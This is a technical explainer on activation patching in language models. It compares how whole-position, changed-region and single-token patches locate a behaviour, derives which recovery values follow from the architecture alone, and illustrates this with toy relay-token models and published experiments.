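# Patch granularity in activation patching: how whole-position, changed-region and single-token patches locate the same behaviour differently

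## Activation patching and the choice of which tokens to patch

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal states of a neural network a given behaviour depends on. An experimenter runs a language model on one prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on a second prompt and overwrites some of the new states with the saved ones. If the output moves towards the answer to the first prompt, the overwritten states held something that the answer depends on. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Its other names include causal tracing and interchange intervention.

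A language model keeps a separate state for each token (a word or word piece) of the prompt, so the experimenter has to decide how many to copy at once. This choice can greatly change the result. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) describes an experiment on trained vectors that disrupt a model's verdicts on syllogisms when placed before the prompt. In one group of 24 cases, copying undisturbed states into every token of the original prompt undid 79% of the change. Copying only the final token undid about 1%, and copying the syllogism's tokens undid almost none of it. An experimenter who ran only the two narrower patches could easily have concluded that the patched layer hardly mattered.

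### How a transformer passes information along

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and numbers their positions from left to right. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, often a few dozen. At each position, the model carries a vector (a long list of numbers) from layer to layer. The vector starts as a learned representation of the token, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

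Each layer adds to the stream twice. Its attention block gathers information from several positions, and its MLP block (a small feed-forward network) transforms the vector at one position without regard to the others. Write h(i, l) for the state at position i after layer l, a(i, l) for what attention adds there and f(i, l) for what the MLP adds. Then

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l).

Because of the causal mask, the term a(i, l) depends only on the previous layer's states at positions 1 to i (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Since f(i, l) depends only on position i, information about one token can reach other positions only through attention, and only from left to right.

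To predict the next token, the model converts the final layer's state at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. A name in the middle of a prompt can therefore affect the answer only if attention carries its influence to the last position, directly or through tokens in between.

### One experiment, step by step

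Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, use a pair of prompts: "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should complete with "German", and "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which it should complete with "English". If every word is one token, each prompt has seven positions, with the name at positions 5 and 6 and "is" at position 7. Real models may split a surname into several tokens, but each position in one run still has a counterpart in the other as long as the two names have the same number of tokens. Hochman and colleagues choose replacement names that meet this condition. For the same reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) applies patching only to alterations that preserve the prompt's length, excluding those that delete or insert words.

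The experiment takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Merkel prompt and the experimenter saves the state at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Gates prompt and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Gates prompt again. At one layer, the experimenter replaces the states at the chosen positions with those from the clean run, and the remaining layers compute onwards from the mixture.

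Repeating the patched run for each layer gives a curve of effect against depth. Calling the Gates prompt "corrupted" is slightly misleading, since nothing is wrong with it; it is chosen to differ from the clean prompt in one respect and match it in the others. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the consequence with a similar pair about political leaders. Patching between Merkel and Joe Biden finds the parts of the model that process which leader is named, but misses the parts that determine that the answer should be a country. Likewise, patching with the mother-tongue pair doesn't reveal what makes the model name a language.

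The usual output score is the logit difference, here m = logit("German") − logit("English"). Anything that raises both languages equally cancels out of it. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probability, because the same addition of 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Recovery, R, then expresses the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

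R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

Suppose m is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. Then R = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has closed half the gap between the corrupted and clean scores. An R of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and an R of 1 means it fully restored the clean score. R can fall outside this range, and it becomes unstable when the gap is small.

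Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the logit difference in this way. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) extends the formula to answers several tokens long by summing the log-probabilities of their tokens. Other studies instead count how often the patched model's answer switches. In the example above, the model's preference flips to "German" at R = 1/3, and by R = 0.5 m is positive and the model prefers "German" to "English" by odds of about 2.7 to 1. A patch that scores one half by recovery would therefore count as a full success by answer switching, if no third token outranked both languages. Curves from two papers can differ solely because the papers use different metrics.

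### Which way to copy, and what

Copying clean states into the corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. It tests whether the copied states are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, noising, copies corrupted states into the clean run and tests whether the clean states were necessary for the behaviour. A noising experiment starts at R = 1, and an effective patch lowers R towards 0.

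Heimersheim and Nanda stress that denoising and noising are not symmetric. Suppose that a model recognises Merkel only when both parts of her name are present. Denoising position 6 at the start of the network then produces something like "Bill Merkel" and restores little, while noising position 6 produces "Angela Gates" and breaks the answer. If either part of the name were enough by itself, denoising one position would restore the answer and noising one would do nothing. A patch that covers both positions avoids the problem in either direction. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda (2023) expects patching " Bill" or " Gates" separately to fail in this way, but expects a patch to work again a few layers later, once a single state contains the fact that the person is Bill Gates.

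Patches also differ in what they copy at a position. A residual-stream patch replaces the entire state h(i, l), which includes everything that earlier layers wrote there. Full recovery at layer 20 therefore shows that the necessary information had arrived by layer 20, though it may have been present since layer 3. A component patch replaces only one block's contribution, a(i, l) or f(i, l), and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged, so it comes closer to isolating what that block did.

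In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) patched both the residual stream and individual components of GPT-2 XL (48 layers), using 1,000 factual statements. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one residual-stream state, at the subject's last token and layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP contributions (over several adjacent layers at once) brought back at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention contributions only 1.6. The residual-stream result locates the information at that token in the middle layers, but only the component patches suggest that MLP blocks put much of it there.

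### Three patch scopes

The patch scope is the set of positions that the experimenter overwrites at a given layer. For the mother-tongue pair, three choices matter most.

| Patch scope | Positions overwritten | Tokens in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-position patch | 1 to 7 | The mother tongue of Bill Gates is |
| Changed-region patch | 5 and 6 | Bill Gates |
| Single-token patch, at the last token | 7 | is |

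The last token is the same word in both prompts, so the changed region does not include the last position. Whatever a patch at "is" recovers must have reached that position through attention. A single-token patch can also be applied at other positions. Meng and colleagues tried each one in turn, and their most striking result came from the last token of the subject, which would be position 6 in the example.

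The literature has no standard names for these scopes. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* calls its broadest patch "all prompt tokens", which excludes the trained vectors placed before the prompt. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* calls the changed region "changed prompt positions", and *Spontaneous Context Restoration* calls it "corrupted positions". The latter paper's "position-group" method patches both this group and the group of all remaining positions. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, contrasts "entity-token" with "final-token" patching. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses "token-level activation patching" for a sweep over single positions.

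"Whole" and "full" can refer to either a vector or a set of positions. Nanda gives "an entire residual stream at a single position" as an example of a coarse patch, and *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), on a model for tabular data, describes replacing the "full activation vector at a single sequence position". Both phrases refer to all the numbers in one vector. In "whole-position patch", "whole" means that the patch covers every position of a layer. The single-token patch in the table replaces only one full vector.

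Researchers have had to choose which tokens to patch since the method was first applied to language models. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) compared prompts such as "The nurse said that" and "The man said that" to locate gender bias in GPT-2. They changed neurons only at the profession word, and kept only professions that the model represents as one token. In 2022, Meng and colleagues patched one state at a time at every token and layer, corrupting the subject with random noise instead of replacing it with a second name. In their 2024 guide, Heimersheim and Nanda list granularity as one of the experimenter's choices, ranging from the residual stream at one layer and position to individual neurons, and advise starting coarse and then refining.

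The guide's scale mostly concerns how much of the computation at a position to replace. Researchers have paid less attention to how many positions to replace together. Zhang and Nanda systematically compared patching methods, varying how they corrupted the prompt, which output metric they used and how many adjacent layers they patched together. They did not compare token scopes, although the scope differed between their experiments. They patched attention heads at all positions, but MLP blocks only at the last token of the subject.

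### Reading depth off a curve

To locate a behaviour in the network, researchers commonly choose a threshold on the patching curve, say R = 0.5, and report the layer at which the curve crosses it as the apparent depth.

People want such a number for practical reasons. Meng and colleagues followed their tracing result by editing the weights of a middle-layer MLP to change what the model recalls about a subject. Agarwal argues that steering a model or monitoring its states may likewise depend on picking the right layers. Relative depth also lets researchers compare models with different numbers of layers. In four models of 28 to 36 layers, Agarwal finds that last-token patches begin to transfer the relation a prompt asks about (such as capital-of) 31% to 44% of the network's depth earlier than the entity (such as France).

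Other papers use apparent depth to check a second method. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares the layers where patching first crosses 0.5 with the layers where it works best to add a function vector, which is a vector that induces a particular task. It treats the two measurements as converging. For the base Llama model they are fairly close, with crossings at layers 12 to 18 and a mean best layer of 11.4. For the instruction-tuned version, the crossings are at layers 24 to 32 and the mean best layer is 11.5, which is hard to count as agreement.

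The measured onset layer also depends on the success threshold. Agarwal defines onset as the first tested layer where the success rate exceeds 0.4 and stays above it at the next tested layer. One experiment patches the last token to transfer the relation in a prompt, for instance from a question about France's capital to one about its language. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 moves relation onset from layer 6 to layer 14. Onset for the entity, such as the country, stays at layer 18, presumably because its success rate rises more steeply across layers. Agarwal therefore bases the main claim on the order of the two onsets, which holds at every threshold tested, rather than on any single layer number.

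Even a sharp crossing does not show what the model computes at that layer. Nanda gives an example from GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, using the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary". In the early layers, patching that one changed token restores the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token and stays there. The sweep shows where the information about which name occurs twice is located, but Nanda points out that it does not show what the model does with that information. The model might detect the repetition at the changed token and send the result to the last token, or it might send the name itself and detect the repetition there. Both mechanisms could produce the same pair of curves.

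In that example, the choice of position makes little difference to the depth, because the effect passes directly from the changed token to the last one. When information passes through tokens in between, there can be layers at which patching only the changed token or only the last token doesn't restore the answer. A changed-region patch and a last-token patch may then give quite different depths for the same behaviour.

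## What each kind of patch must show by construction

Parts of every patching curve follow from the architecture alone and would look the same in a network with random weights. Deriving these parts first makes it easier to see which features of a curve are evidence about the model.

The derivations assume that the clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens, n, and that the patch replaces full residual-stream states h(i, l) at a single layer l. They also assume that the answer is one next token, which the model predicts from the state at position n after the final layer L. Layer 0 means the embeddings, before the first block.

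If a patch covers a scope S at layer l, the positions in S hold clean states and all the others hold corrupted ones. The result is a hybrid state that may not arise from any ordinary prompt. Each later layer takes its input only from the layer before it, so the score of the patched run depends only on this hybrid state.

### Whole-position patches

If S contains every position, the hybrid state is the clean state at layer l. The remaining layers then compute what they computed in the clean run, so R = 1. This holds at every layer, for any pair of prompts with different scores, whatever the model has learned. It fails only if something outside the patched positions also feeds the later layers, as the trained vectors did in the syllogism experiment described earlier.

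A patch that scores 1 at every layer doesn't show where a behaviour is located. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls all-position patching of the residual stream "uninformative" for this reason. The paper examines how a 36-layer Qwen model chooses between earlier and later rewards, and its main residual-stream experiments patch only the last token before the model's choice. It also patches attention and MLP outputs at all positions of a layer. Patching a component's output leaves the rest of the corrupted residual stream in place, so the result is not known in advance.

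### The endpoints of narrower patches

A changed-region patch must give R = 1 at layer 0 and, if the region excludes position n, R = 0 at layer L. At layer 0, the tokens outside the region have the same embeddings in both runs, so replacing the changed tokens' embeddings makes the whole layer match the clean run. At layer L, the answer depends only on position n, so a patch that excludes this position has no effect.

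The last-token patch has the opposite endpoints. If both prompts end in the same token, its embedding is the same in both, so a patch at layer 0 changes nothing and R = 0. At layer L, the patch replaces the only state the model uses to predict the next token, so R = 1.

| Patch scope | R at layer 0 | R between | R at layer L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changed region, without the last token | 1 | not fixed | 0 |
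| Last token, if unchanged | 0 | not fixed | 1 |
| An unchanged token between the changed region and the last token | 0 | not fixed | 0 |
| Any token before the first changed one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final row follows from the causal mask, which stops information about the first change from reaching earlier tokens. Those tokens' states therefore match in both runs at every layer. In the mother-tongue pair, this applies to positions 1 to 4, so patching only the name and "is" has the same effect as a whole-position patch.

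These fixed values are useful for checking code. Jiang (*Refit the Probe*, 2026) patched Mamba-130M, a 24-layer language model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention. A patch after the last layer, at the position where the model gives its answer, restored 1.000 of the gap, which Jiang calls trivial. One layer earlier, the same patch restored 0.975 on a task about odd and even counts and 0.984 on a task about nested brackets. These two figures are informative because the last layer could still have brought in corrupted information from other positions.

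A related identity applies to patches at every layer at once. In attention, each position compares its own query vector with the key vectors of other positions, and collects their value vectors according to how well they match. Keys and values are thus the only channel from one position to another. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, consider replacing the keys and values of all the changed tokens, at every layer, with those from the other prompt. Their proof is by induction:

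1. At layer 0, every unchanged position already matches the other prompt, because its token is the same.
2. Suppose that all unchanged positions match at the input to some layer. Each of them has a matching query, and all the keys and values that it attends to match too, either by this assumption or because the patch replaced them. Its attention output therefore matches.
3. The MLP works on one position at a time, so its output also matches, and so does the state that enters the next layer.

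If a patch covers every changed token in all layers, the model must give the other prompt's answer, because the last position is unchanged. Gao and Gao tested this on prompts that label sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, exchanging the two labels throughout the prompt lowered the log-probability margin of the original answer by 7.18, and the all-layer patch at the label tokens reproduced exactly that change. They conclude that the match only checks the patching code, since it would also occur in a randomly initialised transformer. Their restricted patches are more informative because their effects are not fixed by construction. In SmolLM3-3B, patching the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 alone produced 2.94 of a total change of 5.55.

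### What the endpoints leave open

At layer 0, a changed-region patch recovers the full score difference between the prompts and a last-token patch recovers none of it. At layer L, the reverse is true, so the last-token curve must overtake the changed-region curve somewhere in between. The first layer where it does is the crossover layer. Every model has one, trained or not, as long as the two prompts give different scores and share their last token. The last-token curve also goes from 0 to 1, so it must reach any threshold between them at some layer. Evidence that a model carries out the behaviour at a particular stage therefore comes from where the crossing falls, how steep it is and what happens at the other tokens, not from the existence of an apparent depth.

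*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* reports a result that is partly guaranteed by construction. Its prompts differ only in an occupation, such as "linguist" or "actor", which the model has to repeat at the end. In OLMo-2-13B, the position where patching is effective moves from the subject to the final token between the early and late layers. When the occupation is a single token, the endpoints guarantee the direction of this movement but not the layers at which it happens.

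*Spontaneous Context Restoration* reports that in a 10-layer model, patches at corrupted positions at first have about 20 times the effect of patches at clean positions, but by layers 3 to 4 the clean positions have the larger effect. Much of this reversal comes from the position where the model makes its prediction, which has 17 times the effect of the other clean positions, but the reversal persists when that position is left out. Patching unchanged tokens before the last one has zero effect at the start and end of the network, so nothing in the architecture requires their effect to exceed that of the corrupted tokens at the layers in between. The reversal is therefore evidence that these unchanged tokens carry some of the information.

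How early a curve approaches its endpoint is also informative. For one pair of prompts in *Temporal Preference Concepts*, recovery from last-token patches rises from about 0.1 at layer 20 to about 1.0 at layer 24. Recovery has to reach 1 by the last layer, but here it does so with twelve blocks left to run. Those blocks still receive corrupted states from the rest of the prompt, which makes almost no difference to the choice.

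### Denoising a scope and noising the rest

Denoising S at layer l must give the same score as noising S′, the set of all positions outside S, at the same layer. Denoising inserts clean states at S into the corrupted run, and noising inserts corrupted states at S′ into the clean run. Both create the same hybrid state, with clean states at S and corrupted states at S′, and the later layers compute the score from that state.

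*Temporal Preference Concepts* measures a noising patch by its disruption, the share of the clean-minus-corrupted gap that it removes:

D = (m_clean − m_patched) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

When m_patched is the same in both experiments, recovery and disruption add up to 1:

R(S, l) + D(S′, l) = 1.

If clean states at S suffice to restore the behaviour, then R(S, l) = 1 and D(S′, l) = 0. The second equation means that the clean states outside S were not necessary as long as those inside S stayed clean. Patching the complement in the opposite direction therefore repeats the original experiment and cannot confirm it independently.

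This is consistent with Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other, because they compare denoising and noising the same set, which create different hybrids. At layer 0 of the mother-tongue pair, denoising position 6 and noising every other position both give "Bill Merkel", whereas noising position 6 gives "Angela Gates".

The identity also does not show that a sufficient set is necessary. If either part of a name is enough by itself, each part is sufficient but neither is necessary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling a sufficient set "the mechanism" because other pathways may be equally sufficient. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the problem in terms of logic gates, where noising can recover every input of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, and denoising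 has the reverse limitation.

The algebra is older than activation patching. Causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues brought to language models, divides a treatment's effect into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. The derivation in *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) adds and subtracts a mixed case, in which the intermediate variable behaves as if the treatment had occurred and everything else as if it had not. For patching, the clean prompt is the treatment, the states at S are the intermediate variable and the hybrid is the mixed case:

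m_clean − m_corrupted = (m_clean − m_hybrid) + (m_hybrid − m_corrupted).

Dividing both sides by the left-hand side gives 1 = D(S′, l) + R(S, l). Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) contains the general theorem that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change.

The complement identity holds only for patches of full residual-stream states at a single layer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) classifies experiments on circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) partly by whether they restore or remove clean activations, and whether they act on the circuit or its complement. Restoring the circuit and corrupting its complement are generally not equivalent when the components are spread over several layers. When an experimenter restores the circuit, the components outside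 it recompute their outputs from partly clean inputs. When the experimenter corrupts the complement, those components keep their saved corrupted outputs and the circuit recomputes instead.

Within a single layer, though, the identity saves work. An experimenter who has denoised a set of positions and the set of all remaining positions can calculate the results of noising each set by subtraction. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" also saves work, because it turns denoising a set into noising the same set. *Temporal Preference Concepts* uses this swap in an experiment with 160 prompt pairs about short-term and long-term goals, denoising in both directions instead of doing separate noising runs.

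### A toy model with a relay token

A small model with six blocks and three tokens shows what can happen between the endpoints. Token A, the only one that differs between the prompts, holds a value x, which is +1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. Tokens B and Z start at 0 in both. Block 2 copies x from A to B, block 4 copies it from B to Z, and the other blocks do nothing. The score m is the final value at Z, which is +1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, so R = (m + 1) / 2.

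Consider patches after layer 3. By then B has received x from A, but Z has not yet received it from B.

- Patching A sets it to +1, but B still holds −1 and block 4 copies that to Z. The score is −1 and R = 0.
- Patching B sets it to +1, and block 4 copies that to Z. The score is +1 and R = 1.
- Patching Z replaces 0 with 0. Block 4 then copies −1 from B as before, and R = 0.

Repeating this for every layer gives the full set of curves.

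| Patched token | After layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (changed region) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (relay) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z (last token) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After layers 2 and 3, the usual narrow patches at A and Z recover nothing, even when combined. An experimenter who ran only those patches would see the effect disappear after layer 1 and return after layer 4, with no sign of what carried it in between. The whole-position patch recovers the full effect throughout, but it would do so wherever the information was, so only a patch at B locates it.

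Early patches can also fail in real models, much as the one at Z does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions that forbid a word. Replacing the state at one position with its state from a run without the instruction changes the word's probability by less than 0.01 at every layer from 0 to 17. The paper's explanation is that later layers can still read the instruction from other positions, just as block 4 can still read −1 from B.

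### A second route and the choice of threshold

Real models often send information along more than one route. Suppose Z receives 0.6 of its value from B at block 4 and 0.4 directly from A at block 5. In the unpatched runs, m is still +1 and −1. But if the experimenter patches A after layer 2, 3 or 4, only the direct route carries the clean value, so m = 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.2 and R = 0.4.

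| Patched token | After layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (changed region) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B (relay) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z (last token) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The apparent depth of the behaviour now depends on which curve the experimenter uses and where the threshold lies.

| Rule | Apparent depth |
|---|---|
| A falls below 0.5 | Layer 2 |
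| A falls below 0.3 | Layer 5 |
| Z reaches 0.5 | Layer 4 |
| Z reaches 0.9 | Layer 5 |
| Z overtakes A (crossover layer) | Layer 4 |

These measurements are all valid, but they mark different events: A ceasing to be the main source, A ceasing to matter at all, and Z having received most or nearly all of the value. Changing the strength of the routes can also move the apparent depth, even if the blocks act at the same layers. If the relay carried 0.4 and the direct route 0.6, A would stay above 0.5 until layer 5 instead of falling below it at layer 2, and the crossover layer would move from 4 to 5.

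*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) reports curves of this kind for Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between options. Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model computes the option's score. In the corrupted prompt, every name is paired with another option's description. The table gives recovery in a fine-tuned version of Laya on two of the four question types.

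| Patched tokens | Layer 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (changed region) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers (where the model computes its scores) | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The markers' curve rises in two steps, so the onset is at layer 13 with a threshold of 0.3 and at layer 16 with a threshold of 0.5. In the original version of Laya, on the same questions, the markers reach 0.5 at layer 16 but don't reach 0.9 until layer 20.

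Unlike the models considered so far, Laya lets tokens attend in both directions. The derivation at layer 0 does not use the causal mask, so patching all the changed tokens there would still give exactly 1. The names' curve probably falls short of 1 partly because Khan and colleagues could patch only the 86% of names with matching token counts. The other endpoint is not guaranteed in Laya, because two more layers mix the tokens after the 28 layers in the sweep. The markers still reach 1.00 by layer 24, which is therefore a finding about the model rather than a consequence of the patch's construction.

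Some researchers use the steepest rise in recovery instead of a threshold. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) places the last-token read-out in a comparison task at layer 20, where mean recovery increases most, from 0.09 to 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 would select the same layer, but a threshold of 0.6 would select a later one. The steepest-rise rule avoids this choice but still depends on the relative strength of the routes. In the toy model, it selects layer 4 when the relay carries 0.6 of the value and layer 5 when the relay carries 0.4.

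### Availability and computation

As in Nanda's GPT-2 example, an onset at Z shows when the information became available there, not where the model computed it. Suppose the answer depends on a function of x, such as the language associated with a name. The first toy model could compute this function early or late. In the early version, the MLP in block 1 computes it at A, and blocks 2 and 4 pass on the result. In the late version, blocks 2 and 4 pass on x itself, and the MLP in block 6 computes the function at Z.

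Both versions produce exactly the recovery values in the first toy table. In both, clean information is at A until block 2 has copied it, then at B, and at Z from layer 4 on. But the computation happens three blocks before the onset at Z in one version and two blocks after it in the other. Even patching every token separately at every layer therefore does not distinguish the two versions.

Component patches can separate the two versions. Copying only the clean output of the block 1 MLP at A restores the answer in the early version, provided the later blocks read the computed result and not x. In the late version that MLP does nothing, so the patch has no effect. Patching the block 6 MLP output at Z instead restores the answer in the late version and has no effect in the early one.

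The ambiguity arises because a state contains the results of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron's output restores the answer, but denoising the head alone does not. The head is still essential, but the neuron's clean output already includes the head's effect. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

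In *Temporal Preference Concepts*, residual-stream and attention patches at the last token also give different results for the same decision. Recovery from residual-stream patches rises smoothly between layers 20 and 24, reflecting how much of the information has accumulated at the token. Recovery from patches to single attention outputs is near zero at most layers, with spikes at layers 23 to 25 that show individual contributions to that information.

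### Why a larger scope can recover less

In the toy model, adding tokens to a patch never lowers recovery. The contributions are linear, so the separate recoveries at each layer add up to 1, and none of them is negative. Neither property holds in general.

Suppose three tokens each hold +1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and the last block writes their product at a fourth token, where the model reads the answer. The clean score is +1 and the corrupted score is −1. Patching one of the three tokens gives (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1, which is full recovery. Widening the patch to two tokens gives (+1)(+1)(−1) = −1, which is no recovery, and patching all three gives full recovery again.

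Even in a linear model, opposing contributions can make a smaller patch recover more than a larger one that contains it. If the score is 1.5 times the value at A minus 0.5 times the value at B, patching A alone gives R = 1.5, while patching both gives R = 1. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) notes that a recovery above 1 means the patched prompt's logit gap exceeds the clean prompt's. Heimersheim and Nanda attribute some such results to attention heads that consistently work against the correct answer, because a patch that leaves these heads out can recover more than the full performance. Gao and Gao measured opposing effects within one group of eight attention heads. When they exchanged the labels, patching the heads' values at the label tokens moved the margin by 2.16 towards the exchanged answer, while patching their keys moved it by 0.56 in the opposite direction.

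Khan and colleagues' results also depart from the linear pattern. At layer 12, patching the names alone recovers 0.93, while patching the names, markers and descriptions together recovers 0.89, a difference small enough to be noise. At layer 16, patching the names alone recovers 0.56 and patching the markers alone recovers 0.90. These sum to 1.46, but patching both groups together with the descriptions recovers only 1.00. The two separate recoveries therefore cannot be read as each group's share of the information at that layer.

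## Whole-position patches and when they are informative

Within one model, patching the residual stream at every position recovers the full score gap at every layer, so it cannot locate the behaviour. This holds only if the patch replaces the whole state, the same weights process it afterwards, and the score depends on a single next token. Patches of attention or MLP outputs replace only part of the state. When the patch comes from another version of the model, different weights process the state afterwards. Longer answers also depend on tokens that the model processes later. In these three cases, the share of the gap recovered at each layer depends on what the model has learned, so patching every position can be informative.

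Leaving a few tokens out of the patch also breaks the identity, though sometimes only slightly. Khan and colleagues patched the options' names, descriptions and markers in one version of Laya, but not the question, and restored at least 86% of the gap at every layer. By the complement identity, corrupting everything outside that patch would remove at most 14% of the gap. The nearly flat curve therefore limits how much the omitted tokens can matter, but it does not show at what depth the behaviour arises.

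### Attention and MLP outputs at every position

If patching one block's output at every token gives high recovery, that output differs between the prompts at one or more tokens in a way that affects the answer.

In the toy model with the relay token, an all-position sweep detects both copying steps, but a last-token sweep detects only the later one. Block 2 copies x from A to B, and block 4 copies it from B to Z. Patching block 2's output at every token puts +1 at B, which block 4 copies to Z, so R = 1. Patching block 4's output at every token also gives R = 1, and patching any other block gives 0. Patching only at Z still gives R = 1 for block 4 but gives 0 for block 2, which writes nothing there.

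*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* contains the same comparison in a real model, the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. Its experiment uses 160 pairs of 34-token prompts, and each prompt describes a goal and asks whether it is short-term or long-term. In one pair, the clean prompt is about cooking dinner for the family and the corrupted prompt is about becoming a top chef. The answer to restore is "short" in one direction of patching and "long" in the other.

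At the last token, residual-stream patches had no detectable effect on the logit difference through layer 19. Recovery then climbed from below 10% at layer 20 to about 80% at layer 27 (84% when "short" was correct, 80% when "long" was), and the last eight layers slowly added the rest. Patches of attention outputs at the same token had their main effects at layers 21, 24, 26 and 30. MLP outputs had smaller effects there, with a maximum of 0.13 against 0.31 for attention. Someone who looked only at this token would conclude that the relevant computation happens from about layer 20 onwards.

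Patching the outputs at all 34 tokens gives a different list. The right-hand column of the table ranks the layers by effect size.

| Output patched | Main layers, last token only | Main layers, all 34 tokens (without layer 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 21, 24, 26, 30 | 24, 26, 30, 18, then 21 and 19 |
| MLP | 27, 28, 31 | 18, 8, 10, 27, 9, 11 |

The middle-layer MLPs are probably missing from the last-token results for the same reason that block 2 is missing at Z. Single-token patches of the residual stream show that the tokens describing the goal carry the effect in the early layers. The words "short-term or long-term" in the question carry some of it from layer 12 to layer 26, and the last token takes over from about layer 20. The output of an MLP at layer 8 can therefore contribute to the effect at the words "top chef" but be irrelevant at the last token.

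This comparison establishes that layer 18's attention matters mostly for what it writes at tokens other than the last. *Temporal Preference Concepts* suggests that the effect comes from several tokens, each contributing too little to detect. That may be right, but one large contribution at a single earlier token would produce the same result, and the paper discusses its token-by-token attention results only for the last token.

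The researchers leave out layer 0, although its attention and MLP outputs both score very high. The first layer's outputs depend mostly on the tokens themselves, so copying them at every position gives the later layers much of the clean goal text. Attention then carries this to the answer, much as if the experimenter had changed the prompt. The patch changes little at positions where the two prompts have the same token. The high score thus reflects the difference in wording and is not evidence that the model judges time horizons in its first layer.

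This problem continues into the next few layers, which also work out what words and phrases mean. A patch at every position copies all of that information, whether or not it concerns time. The effects at layers 8 to 11 could therefore partly come from recognising phrases such as "top chef". The paper raises the related concern that its long-term prompts often contain words of achievement, and 46% of the pairs concern careers or mastery. It proposes comparing, for example, fixing a bike before lunch with fixing old bikes over many years, and also patching between two goals of the same kind. The case that the middle-layer MLPs process time horizons would be much stronger if they still had a large effect in the first comparison and little effect in the second.

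Another experiment in the same paper also patches component outputs at all positions, but on 71 pairs of prompts about choosing between earlier and later rewards. Attention at layer 24 again ranks first, which suggests that this result is robust. However, the leading MLP layers are 35 and 31, and layers 8 to 11 do not stand out. Both experiments patch all positions, so the disagreement about MLPs must come from something else, most likely the task or the wording of the prompts.

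### Exchanges between two versions of a model

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, copies states between a base language model and the same model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example dialogues. Both versions process the same prompt. Copying the output of layer l at every position creates a hybrid network with the donor's first l layers and the recipient's remaining ones. This is called model stitching.

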